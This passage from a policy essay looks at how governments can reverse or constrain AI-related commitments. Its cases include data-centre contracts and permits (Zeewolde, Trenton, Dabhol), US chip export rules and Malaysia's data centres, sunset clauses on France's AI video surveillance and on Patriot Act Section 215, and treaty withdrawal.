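A data centre stays where it was built, so the local government can tax it, inspect it or refuse it a permit, which it can't do to a copy of a model on a private drive. How easily a newly elected government can cancel a computing deal it dislikes still depends heavily on whether construction has begun and on what the previous government signed.

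### The obsolescing bargain

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power moves between investors and governments, mainly in mining and oil. Before an investor builds anything, several countries may want the project, so the host offers generous terms such as low taxes. Once the mine is open, the investor can't move it and the host knows the mine makes money, so the host can demand better terms. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*.

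Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build, earns $250 million a year and costs $100 million a year to run, leaving the owner $150 million a year. If the host government had announced a levy of $120 million a year before construction, the owner would not have built it, because the remaining $30 million a year is too little to justify spending $1 billion. If the government introduces the levy after construction, the owner will probably stay, because leaving would mean giving up that $30 million a year.

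Data centres fit the theory less well than mines do. The chips account for much of the cost, and they can be moved, unlike the halls, cooling systems and grid connection. They become outdated within several years, so the owner must repeatedly decide whether to buy new ones for the same site. A host government that taxed the first chips too heavily might never get replacements. Seizing the building would also gain it little unless it could find customers and buy new chips from abroad.

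Vernon's theory also concerns changing a deal's terms rather than ending it. A government that wants more tax revenue gains leverage by waiting until the data centre is open, but one that wants no data centre should act before construction, when the investor has spent little and can claim less compensation.

### How investors protect themselves

Investors know their position will weaken, so they negotiate protection in advance. If the government is also the customer, a take-or-pay contract obliges it to keep paying for capacity it no longer wants. A termination fee sets the price of leaving early, often as a share of the remaining payments. A *stabilisation clause* protects the investor from changes in the law. If a new parliament doubled the electricity tax, the data centre would keep paying the old rate or the government would refund the difference.

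Even without a contract, a developer in the United States can often finish a building after the zoning rules change if it holds a valid permit and has spent substantial money in reliance on it. The details of this doctrine, called *vested rights*, vary from state to state.

Foreign investors may also be able to use *investor-state arbitration*. Many investment treaties let them bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal instead of the country's own courts. Tribunals usually order compensation rather than restore a cancelled permit. If the government doesn't pay, the investor can try to seize some of the government's commercial property in other countries.

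The compensation can run to billions of dollars even if the investor has built nothing. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay about $5.8 billion, including interest, to Tethyan Copper, a joint venture of Canadian and Chilean mining companies, because a provincial government had refused it a mining lease. Tethyan had spent only a small fraction of that sum on exploration, but the arbitrators based the damages on the profits they expected the mine to make. The award was almost as large as the rescue loan of about $6 billion that the International Monetary Fund approved for Pakistan the same month. Pakistan later settled the dispute and let the Canadian company develop the mine.

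A data centre company might find it harder to win such a large award, because arbitrators can estimate how much copper is in the ground, whereas nobody can say with much confidence what an hour of computing will sell for in 2040. But a small state can't count on a tribunal being cautious, and it may settle to avoid the cost of defending a claim.

Strong buyers can write contracts that are easier for them to end. American federal contracts generally let the government terminate for its own convenience. The contractor recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. A small country's ministry buying from a large cloud company may have to accept the seller's standard terms.

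### Is it cheaper to cancel or to keep paying?

Suppose a government signed a ten-year take-or-pay contract for computing at $100 million a year (the numbers are invented). A new government takes office after two years, when eight payments totalling $800 million remain. It can end the contract by immediately paying a termination fee of 60% of that amount, or $480 million.

The government would pay the $480 million cancellation fee now, whereas keeping the contract would spread $800 million over eight years. If it can borrow or invest at 6% a year, the eight payments are worth about $621 million today, so cancelling would save less than the $320 million difference. The new government may also need some of the computing. In the second column of the table, it needs half the capacity and can buy that elsewhere for $30 million a year, because prices have fallen.

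| | Needs no computing | Needs half the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the contract | $621 million | $621 million |
| Termination fee | $480 million | $480 million |
| Replacement computing, in today's money | $0 | $186 million |
| Cost of cancelling | $480 million | $666 million |
| Cheaper choice | Cancel, saving $141 million | Keep, saving $45 million |

A government that needs no computing could also keep the contract and rent the capacity to someone else, if the contract allows it. At $30 million a year in rent, keeping the contract would cost a net $435 million, which is less than the fee. A minister who had promised voters to end the deal might still prefer to pay the fee.

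If a customer cancels a contract that has no termination clause, a court that awards damages for breach normally subtracts what the supplier earned, or reasonably could have earned, by selling the capacity to someone else. Cancelling could therefore be cheap when computing is scarce. Suppliers try to avoid this by drafting take-or-pay payments as a debt, which the customer owes in full even if the supplier finds another buyer.

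AI companies make such commitments on a far larger scale. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, though its revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter.

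Anthropic's accounts also give a rough idea of what flexibility costs. The company blamed its $567 million operating loss in that quarter mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which it wrote "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. Part of the extra cost is for the freedom to leave sooner, and part reflects how urgently Anthropic needed capacity. A ministry that wants to be able to leave a contract after a year should expect to pay more too.

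Long leases probably make data centre owners fight harder for their permits. An owner with a tenant signed for 15 years would lose all that rent if a town stopped the project, so it can justify spending more on lawyers and offering the town more, such as a new substation or a quieter cooling system.

### How opponents stopped Meta at Zeewolde

In early 2021, Meta announced plans for five server halls outside Zeewolde, a small Dutch town. The 166-hectare complex would have been the largest data centre in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Court strikes down Meta's data center plans in Zeewolde* (2023). Opponents disliked its size, its location on farmland and its electricity demand, which would have equalled that of a city of 460,000 people. Meta planned it before the current boom in large AI models, but a data centre built for AI today also needs land, permits and power from a town.

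The town council changed the zoning on 16 December 2021 to allow the project. Meta still needed the land, and the Dutch state owned nearly half of it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Senate throws spanner in works of Facebook’s giant data centre plans* (2021). On 21 December the Senate asked the government not to sell until it had a national policy on data centres.

In March 2022, Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that opposed the data centre, doubled its seats to ten and won a one-seat majority. Its leader, Tom Zonneveld, still thought it would be "very difficult" to reverse the zoning plan. In NL Times' *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results* (2022), he said Meta still needed permits from the province and the water board, and the state's agreement to sell its land. He planned to slow the project at each step.

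On 22 March the Senate adopted a second motion, asking the government to use its planning powers to block the data centre until it had checked that the project fitted national policy. Meta put the project on hold an hour later, according to DutchNews.nl's *Facebook puts Zeewolde data centre plan on hold after protests* (2022). Zonneveld said he had never expected things to move so quickly.

Hugo de Jonge, the minister responsible for planning, also opposed the data centre. The state had set conditions for selling the land, including low energy use, solar panels and the reuse of waste heat. The municipality submitted revised plans, and De Jonge had TNO, a Dutch research institute, assess them. On 10 June, Reuters (2022) reported that the state would not yet sell the land because the project did not meet the conditions.

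De Jonge had also asked the state's lawyers for other ways to block the project. He told senators in a letter (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening*, 2022) that he could not use the instruments in planning and municipal law at that point. A temporary ban on changing the land's use was in force, but it would expire in mid-November. The state's best way to block the project was therefore to refuse to sell the fields it owned. Meta would have struggled to claim compensation for a refusal, because the state would not have taken anything from it.

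Meta cancelled the project in July, saying there was no "good match" between the data centre and the location (DutchNews.nl, *Not a good match*, 2022).

The zoning plan was still valid, and several opponents continued their court case against it. The council argued that the opponents no longer had anything to gain because Meta had left. The Netherlands' highest administrative court disagreed, since another company could have used the same plan. On 20 September 2023, the court annulled the plan because the council had approved it without showing that the state would sell its land (Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak, 2023). The annulment also covered a 35-hectare business park next to the data centre.

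The court objected to how the council had justified the zoning plan, but it did not bar Zeewolde from ever having a data centre. NL Times reported that nobody could now revive the plans, even with a different company. That is true of that zoning plan, but a later council could try again if the state agreed and national rules allowed it.

The reversal passes all four tests for this site, but local voters were not solely responsible for it. The first Senate motion came three months before the election, and the state's refusal to sell could have stopped the project whoever governed Zeewolde. The election probably made it easier for national politicians to oppose Meta, because they were no longer overruling a town that wanted the data centre. Meta also had fairly little to lose by leaving, since it had not begun construction and could build elsewhere.

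### Projects that are harder to stop

In 2025, Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning to allow data centres, and the developer Prologis obtained approval for a campus of nearly a million square feet. In November 2026, about 80% of voters backed a city charter amendment banning data centres that need more than 25 megawatts, and the Prologis campus would need 250.

Prologis sued the city on 12 November. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the city can't apply the ban to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project". If most of the construction is complete, Prologis seems to have a good case. If the company won, the amendment would still prevent later projects of that size, but the voters would have to live with the campus that prompted it.

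Trenton's vote was part of wider opposition to data centres. Giella cites a count by the election site Ballotpedia, which found that voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that month. They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres. Some of the 27 only expressed opposition, so the total is not a count of cancelled projects.

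Opponents elsewhere failed to get any restriction. On 12 November the council of Westlake, Texas, voted 5–0 for a data centre of 1.1 million square feet near its border with Keller. Focal News' *Westlake Council Unanimously Backs 1.1 Million-Square-Foot Data Center* (2026) reports that people in Keller objected to the noise, the environmental risks and a lack of openness, and that the vote followed months of legal fighting. The opponents from Keller could not vote in Westlake's elections, so they could not replace the council as Zeewolde's voters had.

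Even a local majority needs politicians willing to act. In October 2026, Memphis's leaders rejected an 18-month pause that would have covered only new data centre development. Two weeks earlier, a meeting on the subject had ended in protests and a fist fight at City Hall (Gainor and Reiss, 2026, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*).

An older dispute over a power station in India shows what can happen when a poorer government cancels a project after signing a long contract. The contract was much like one for computing. In 1993 Maharashtra's state electricity board agreed to buy power for 20 years from a plant that the American company Enron planned to build at Dabhol. The board had to pay for the plant's capacity even if it did not need the electricity.

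A coalition that had campaigned against the deal won the state election in March 1995 and cancelled the project in August, after construction had begun. Enron started arbitration in London. By early 1996 the new government had accepted a revised deal that lowered the price of electricity but committed the state to a larger plant.

The first part of the plant opened in 1999. The board found the plant's electricity too expensive and stopped paying. The plant closed in 2001, the year Enron went bankrupt. Two other American shareholders, General Electric and Bechtel, pursued claims until they settled in 2005.

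Maharashtra's new government had the power to cancel the project, but it reversed the cancellation within six months because it faced the threat of a large award and the state needed electricity. Dutch politicians had neither problem in 2022, since they had no contract to buy anything from Meta and the Netherlands could do without the data centre.

### The chip rule that nobody enforced

Governments can also inherit rules about computing, which are often easier to undo than buildings. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the *AI diffusion rule*. It would have required licences to export advanced AI chips worldwide, though eighteen close allies would have faced few restrictions. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Malaysia, would have faced limits on how many they could import. The rule also covered the weights of some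 advanced models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. On 13 May, Donald Trump's Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The chip industry and several American allies had opposed the Biden rule.

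The new administration could withdraw the rule easily because it acted two days before anyone had to comply. No business had come to depend on the new licences, and nobody could claim compensation for losing a restriction. The companies and foreign governments that had objected to the rule could not have withdrawn it themselves. They got what they wanted because an American election replaced the officials who could, and the new ones had their own reasons to agree.

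The result did not last for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the diffusion rule would also have limited. In November 2026 the same administration introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to all five. The new rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, which officials had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies had been unsure until then whether some of the old rule's provisions still applied.

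### Restricting chips that are already abroad

The United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips since 2022. Many rented them in other countries instead. A company in Shanghai could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, without any chip entering China. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security had long treated such rentals, like remote use of cloud software, as outside its export rules.

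The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs an American licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. The main exception is for systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

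A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be enough. The rule adds up sites that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several small ones.

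American export law covers certain goods wherever they are, even years after delivery, and it treats a change of user or use within a foreign country as a transfer that can require a licence. A chip in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, can therefore need a new licence without moving if the data centre starts renting it to a Chinese company on a large scale. This applies even if the present owner had no part in the original purchase.

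Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't must stop or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

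American officials can't take the chips back or switch them off under this rule, but they can refuse to let the operator buy more, which most operators will want to do. Suppose an operator's chips will last another four years and earn $60 million a year from Chinese customers. If the operator drops those customers, the chips will sit idle for six months and then earn $40 million a year from others. The operator also expects to make $150 million from its next purchase of American chips.

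| | Keep the Chinese customers without a licence | Find other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from present chips | $240 million | $140 million |
| Earnings from the next American chips | $0 | $150 million |
| Total | $240 million | $290 million |

In this example, with invented figures, the operator complies even though nobody can take away its current chips. The threat would fail if the operator could make more than $50 million from chips bought elsewhere, perhaps from China. It would also fail against an operator that planned to close in four years anyway. The United States could add other penalties, such as putting the operator on a trade blacklist.

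The obsolescing bargain does not weaken a chip supplier in the way it weakens a mine owner, who can't threaten to withhold a mine that is already built. A chip supplier's customers have to buy again every few years, and its government can use each new sale to impose conditions on the chips they already have.

The rule will be hard to enforce because data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and a Chinese company could rent through several intermediaries. The bureau will often depend on information from the operator or the host government. It has therefore threatened import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a worse status under American export controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

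### Malaysia's position as a host

Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the country's approved investment, or RM123.5 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Only some of this investment depends on Chinese customers. American companies are Malaysia's largest foreign investors, and they don't need the new country licence for their own chips if their suppliers meet reporting requirements.

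Malaysia's government did not resist the rule. The day before it took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements. He said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that tenants had illegally traded or re-exported chips, and that it could not "simply accuse" anyone.

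On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Within days, the Malaysian government helped enforce the blacklisting by having its investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Malaysia had good reason to cooperate, since losing access to new chips would damage much more of its data centre industry than losing these customers.

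The costs may fall on people who had no say in the rule. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, and would have to pay a penalty if they didn't use it. This estimate comes from one anonymous source, and Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, was less pessimistic. He said investors had become more selective but had not fled, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

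If the American rule takes away such an operator's customers, the operator must still pay the electricity company, just as a government must still pay for a computing contract it no longer wants. A clause releasing the operator from its electricity contract if foreign export rules change would help it, but the electricity company would then need someone else to pay for the power lines it had built.

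Malaysia's own access to computing has also become less secure. If a ministry wanted servers with advanced chips to run a standby copy of an open model, its supplier would now need an American licence. The ministry could instead rent computing from an American company in Johor, but the US government would have authority over that company. A decision made in the United States could therefore cut off the ministry's access, even though the data centre is in Malaysia.

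Malaysia can lobby for changes, and the bureau is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A later American administration could also drop the rule, as Trump's dropped the diffusion rule. By then, some Malaysian operators may have given up their Chinese customers and abandoned half-planned sites, and repealing the rule would not oblige anyone to come back.

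## Laws that expire: France's AI video surveillance

The American rule on exported chips has no end date, so its opponents have to persuade officials in Washington to repeal it. When a law has a sunset clause, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. France passed such a law in 2023 to let police and transport companies monitor crowds with AI around the Paris Olympics. The permission expired in March 2025, was reinstated a year later and now runs to the end of 2030.

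### Who has to win the vote?

Suppose a 100-seat chamber has passed a law allowing AI surveillance. After an election, 45 members oppose the law, 55 support it, and everyone votes.

| Rule | What the opponents need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The law is permanent | 51 votes to repeal it | It stays |
| The law is permanent, and the opponents control a second chamber | A majority in both chambers to repeal it | It stays |
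| The law expires, and renewal needs a simple majority | 50 votes to stop renewal | It stays |
| The law expires, and renewal needs 60 votes | 41 votes to stop renewal | It ends |
| The law expires, and the opponents control a second chamber that must agree | A majority in the second chamber | It ends |

The expiry date helps opponents end the law only if they control a *veto point*, a body whose consent is needed to change or renew a rule, or if the voting rule lets a minority block renewal. It makes no difference to a group that has only 45 seats.

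The majority must also be unable to change that voting rule. If the 60-vote requirement is in an ordinary law, the 55 supporters can repeal it before the deadline and then renew the surveillance law by simple majority. A constitution can prevent this, but few expiring laws have that protection. Treaties can also make inaction decide the outcome, as when United Nations sanctions on Iran returned automatically in 2025.

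An expiry date helps opponents even if they have no veto. To keep the law, the government has to find time in parliament, defend its record and perhaps publish an evaluation. It may also offer concessions if its majority is shaky.

French opposition parties have few ways to block a law. If the two chambers of parliament cannot agree, the government can ask the National Assembly to decide alone, so the Senate can usually delay a law but not stop it. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a new law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike it down only if it finds it unconstitutional.

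### What France allowed for the Olympics

Before 2023, some French towns and transport companies were already using AI to analyse camera footage, though it was unclear whether this was legal. Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023 gave the practice a legal basis until 31 March 2025. Opposition deputies had referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which upheld Article 10 in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*.

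The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) summarises the rules. Police, fire services and the security staff of two transport companies, SNCF and RATP, could run the software on live camera images. They could use it only at sporting, recreational or cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, and on transport serving those events. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for a renewable period of up to a month.

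A decree listed eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- intrusions into closed areas
- people on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

When the software detects one of these, it alerts an operator, who checks the image and decides whether to send someone. The law banned facial recognition. The software appeals to transport operators such as SNCF because SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them.

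### What the evaluators found

The law also required an evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (January 2025) found that accuracy depended heavily on the task. The table gives results from the two transport companies. The SNCF intrusion figures cover all six of its test events, and the other figures cover only the Olympics.

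| Operator and task | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts the operator found relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, overcrowding | 346 | 12% | 1 |
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| SNCF, intrusion | 893 | 26% | Not given |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 62% | 21 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 78% | 2 |

The software's alerts were often useless, even when they were correct. Of the 102 abandoned objects that SNCF's software correctly detected, 81 were cleaning equipment. RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics and found 14 of them relevant, or about one in 150. The software also mistook benches, puddles and, more seriously, homeless people for abandoned objects. Fire detection reacted to car headlights and illuminated signs, and in Cannes the software once reported a pavement as a fallen person.

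At the Cannes film festival, the software produced 37,194 alerts. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone out. Later tests in Cannes went better after the town chose its cameras more carefully and raised the threshold for alerts. But across all the town's events, staff sent officers out in response to an alert only once, to inspect a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair.

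These figures count false alarms but give little information about the incidents the software missed. Someone would have had to watch the same footage and record every incident to measure those misses, which the committee found hard to assess.

The Olympics were also a poor test of the software's usefulness. So many police were on duty that they would have noticed most problems anyway, and one camera watched a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The Paris police sent someone out in response to an alert only once, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, a site too large for patrols to cover fully. The committee concluded that the software's operational value was "limited but real". It also found that the experiment, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties. It left politicians to decide whether to end the system, extend it or make it permanent.

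In February 2025 the Senate's laws committee considered the results too thin to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and recommended an extension. This was reasonable, because most tests outside the Olympics lasted only two or three days. But an expiry date is supposed to put the burden of proof on a law's supporters. If weak results justify an extension, a disappointing experiment can continue for as long as a successful one. The committee could have reduced this problem by specifying which results would justify stopping, such as a share of false alerts above a set limit.

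From early on, the system's users wanted to keep it. In September 2024, months before the evaluation came out, the Paris police chief told deputies that he strongly favoured renewal and would push for it. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the tests to continue. Some staff wanted the software to do more, including searching automatically for individuals and detecting street sellers. These requests came from people who had used it for a few weeks at most, and dependence grows with use, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

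### One failed extension and two successful ones

The government soon sought an extension to 2027, which it added to a bill on transport security, according to *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, Bouloux's written question to the interior minister. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025, more than three weeks after the permission had expired.

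The Council objected on procedural grounds and did not rule on the surveillance itself. The French constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the bill it amends. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, explains that the Council found no such link between the extension and the transport bill. That finding may seem strict, since the transport operators SNCF and RATP were two of the main users of the surveillance. The president signed the rest of the bill four days later, according to the Journal officiel's *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (2025). To revive the extension, the government needed only to put it in a more suitable bill.

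The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps included an extension of the AI video surveillance experiment. Opponents first tried to remove the extension in December 2025 with *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), but the Assembly's laws committee rejected it. According to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, one speaker in the committee defended the extension partly because it was short, saying that an experiment was not meant to go on forever. The bill became law on 20 March 2026 and allowed the system until 31 December 2027, about two years before the Games that were supposed to justify it.

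Within three months, deputies were debating another extension, this time in the Ripost bill, a set of public order measures on issues such as illegal raves and nitrous oxide. K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) argued in *Amendement n° CL513* that the evaluation had been very mixed and that the new bill also widened the system's scope. The laws committee adopted their amendment, which deleted the extension. The government then restored the extension in the full chamber through an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Green deputies tried to keep the 2027 date with a proposal by Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, but failed. The committee's vote therefore delayed the extension briefly but could not block it.

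Parliament passed the bill on 21 July (RTL, *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants*, 2026). The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026). It had appeared in the official gazette by early September (Banque des Territoires, *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée*, 2026).

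| Date | Event | End date of the permission |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Olympics law | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | Council strikes out the first extension | Already expired |
| 20 March 2026 | Law for the 2030 Games | 31 December 2027 |
| 14 August 2026 | Council upholds most of the Ripost law | 31 December 2030 |

The experiment was meant to last less than two years. If nothing changes, it will end more than seven and a half years after it began, with a gap of nearly one year.

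La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the system has also expanded beyond events. Authorities can now use it around buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether that exposure is permanent or due to exceptional circumstances. Each authorisation can last three months instead of one, and authorities can renew it while the threat persists. La Quadrature opposes the system and warns that this could make it almost permanent in some places. The government's amendment requires authorities to suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer hold, but they may always hold at a railway station permanently exposed to terrorism. In early September the minister had not yet published the list of places.

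The opponents' only real success was the gap between March 2025 and March 2026, which they owed to a court's view of how governments may amend bills. It is unclear how much surveillance stopped during that year. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), a deputy said that some cities had already acquired such systems in breach of the law. La Quadrature similarly complains that many shops use AI to spot thieves, although France's highest administrative court and its privacy regulator have found the software unlawful. Cities and shops can keep using the software without legal permission, so someone still has to inspect them.

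### An American surveillance power that did lapse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set an expiry date for 16 of its surveillance provisions. One of them, Section 215, let the FBI obtain court orders for almost any business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency used it for years to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Congress ended that practice in 2015. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020.

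Most members of Congress still supported it. The House of Representatives passed a renewal by 278 votes to 136 that March. In May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16, which had to go back to the House. Donald Trump, who believed the FBI had misused its surveillance powers against his 2016 campaign, then threatened a veto, and House leaders cancelled their vote. Four years later, Congress had not restored the power.

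If Section 215 had been permanent, the same disagreement would have kept it in force, because its opponents did not have the votes to repeal it. The expiry date let them win by preventing the House, the Senate and the president from agreeing on one text. They were also lucky that the NSA had less reason to fight for renewal, having shut down its remaining phone records programme in 2019 because it was expensive and produced little.

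After the lapse, the FBI could still use the power for investigations that had begun before the deadline, and an older law let it request records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

### How often do expiry dates end anything?

Section 215's expiry was unusual even within the Patriot Act. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the act's 16 expiring provisions permanent. The other two, Section 215 and a power to wiretap suspects who keep changing phones, lapsed in 2020, after more than 18 years and several renewals.

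An even closer precedent dates from 2015, when France let its intelligence services run algorithms on internet and phone connection data to look for signs of terrorism. The experiment was due to end in 2018, but the French parliament extended it twice and made it permanent in 2021. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 was originally meant to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing and replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001.

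Expiry dates have ended public bodies more often than surveillance powers. In Texas, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue them. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission counts roughly 95 agencies abolished since 1977, out of several hundred reviews, but other bodies took over the work of more than half of those agencies. Many of the abolished agencies were small and had few defenders outside the professions they regulated. Surveillance powers have much stronger defenders in interior ministries and police forces.

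These examples are not a random sample, and counting only the laws that ended misses those that lawmakers improved in order to renew them. Congress, for instance, used the 2015 deadline for Section 215 to end bulk collection. But an expiry date can also help a controversial law pass, because doubtful members can vote for an experiment more easily than for a permanent power. If most such laws are then renewed, sunset clauses may lead to more surveillance over time than a single vote on a permanent law would have.

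### When the expiring law is a protection

An expiry date also makes it easier for a powerful lobby to end a law that protects people. In 1994 the United States banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Polls in 2004 suggested that most Americans wanted to keep the ban, and in March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another bill. The gun lobby then turned against the whole bill, which the Senate rejected by 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban expired that September. The lobby would have had a much harder time winning a public vote to repeal the ban.

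A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would be vulnerable in the same way. If it expired every three years, developers would only have to persuade one chamber, or the people who control its timetable, to do nothing. When tax breaks expire repeatedly, politicians can also collect donations from the same companies each time the breaks come up for renewal, as the American tax law scholar Rebecca Kysar pointed out in 2006.

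One response is to put expiry dates on powers and permissions but not on protections. This would work well for some laws, but people often disagree about whether a law grants a power or provides a protection. La Quadrature sees the French system as a danger to the public, while the Paris police see it as a way to protect crowds. Before supporting a sunset clause, a small state or a users' group should therefore ask whether it could block a renewal. If it could not, and the law protects it, it would be better off with a permanent law.

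### Biden's executive order lasted 15 months

A president can end a predecessor's executive order without waiting for an expiry date or winning a vote. Joe Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, more than any model known at the time had used. Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told agencies to review their actions under it and suspend, revise or cancel any that conflicted with his own AI policy.

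Biden had used an executive order because Congress was unlikely to pass a comparable law. That let him act quickly, but it also let Trump revoke the order without anyone's agreement. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have required developers to report every quarter, but it had not finished it when Biden left office. To repeal a finished regulation, the new administration would normally have had to publish a proposal, take comments and justify the change in court if someone sued. To repeal a law, it would have needed both chambers of Congress to vote for it.

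Some of the work outlasted Biden's order. The AI Safety Institute, which his Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models, kept operating under Trump. In June 2025 Trump gave it a new mission and its present name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later it tested Fable's safeguards. Trump kept it because it was useful to him, and Biden's order could not have forced him to.

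Trump's own order of June 2026 invites developers to show new models to the government before release. His successor could likewise cancel it on 20 January 2029.

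## Treaty withdrawal and the 2025 return of UN sanctions on Iran

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, but leaving a treaty usually takes longer because most treaties require a notice period. Withdrawal ends a member's own obligations but doesn't restrict what other countries build or sell, so it is a poor way for a small state to stop someone else's AI. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a different mechanism, *snapback*, which restores earlier measures automatically unless a vote prevents it. This let them bring back United Nations sanctions on Iran over the objections of Russia and China, which could have vetoed new sanctions.

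### How a state leaves a treaty

Under the general rules in Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state can leave a treaty in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other members agree. Helfer (2005) found in *Exiting Treaties* that most withdrawal clauses don't require a state to give reasons, and that a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are stricter and usually require a departing state to name "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, although that state itself decides whether such events have happened.

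Under Article 56, members of a treaty with no withdrawal clause can't leave unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, they must give 12 months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no such clause. The UN replied that it could leave only if every other member agreed.

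Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are hard to meet. The members must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Hungary tried to use this argument to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

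A member of an AI treaty would find it even harder to argue that it had not foreseen rapid progress, since fear of such progress would probably be the reason for the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But negotiators would surely discuss that possibility beforehand, which would make it hard to call unforeseen, so a member that wants a way out should ask for a withdrawal clause.

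### How often do states leave?

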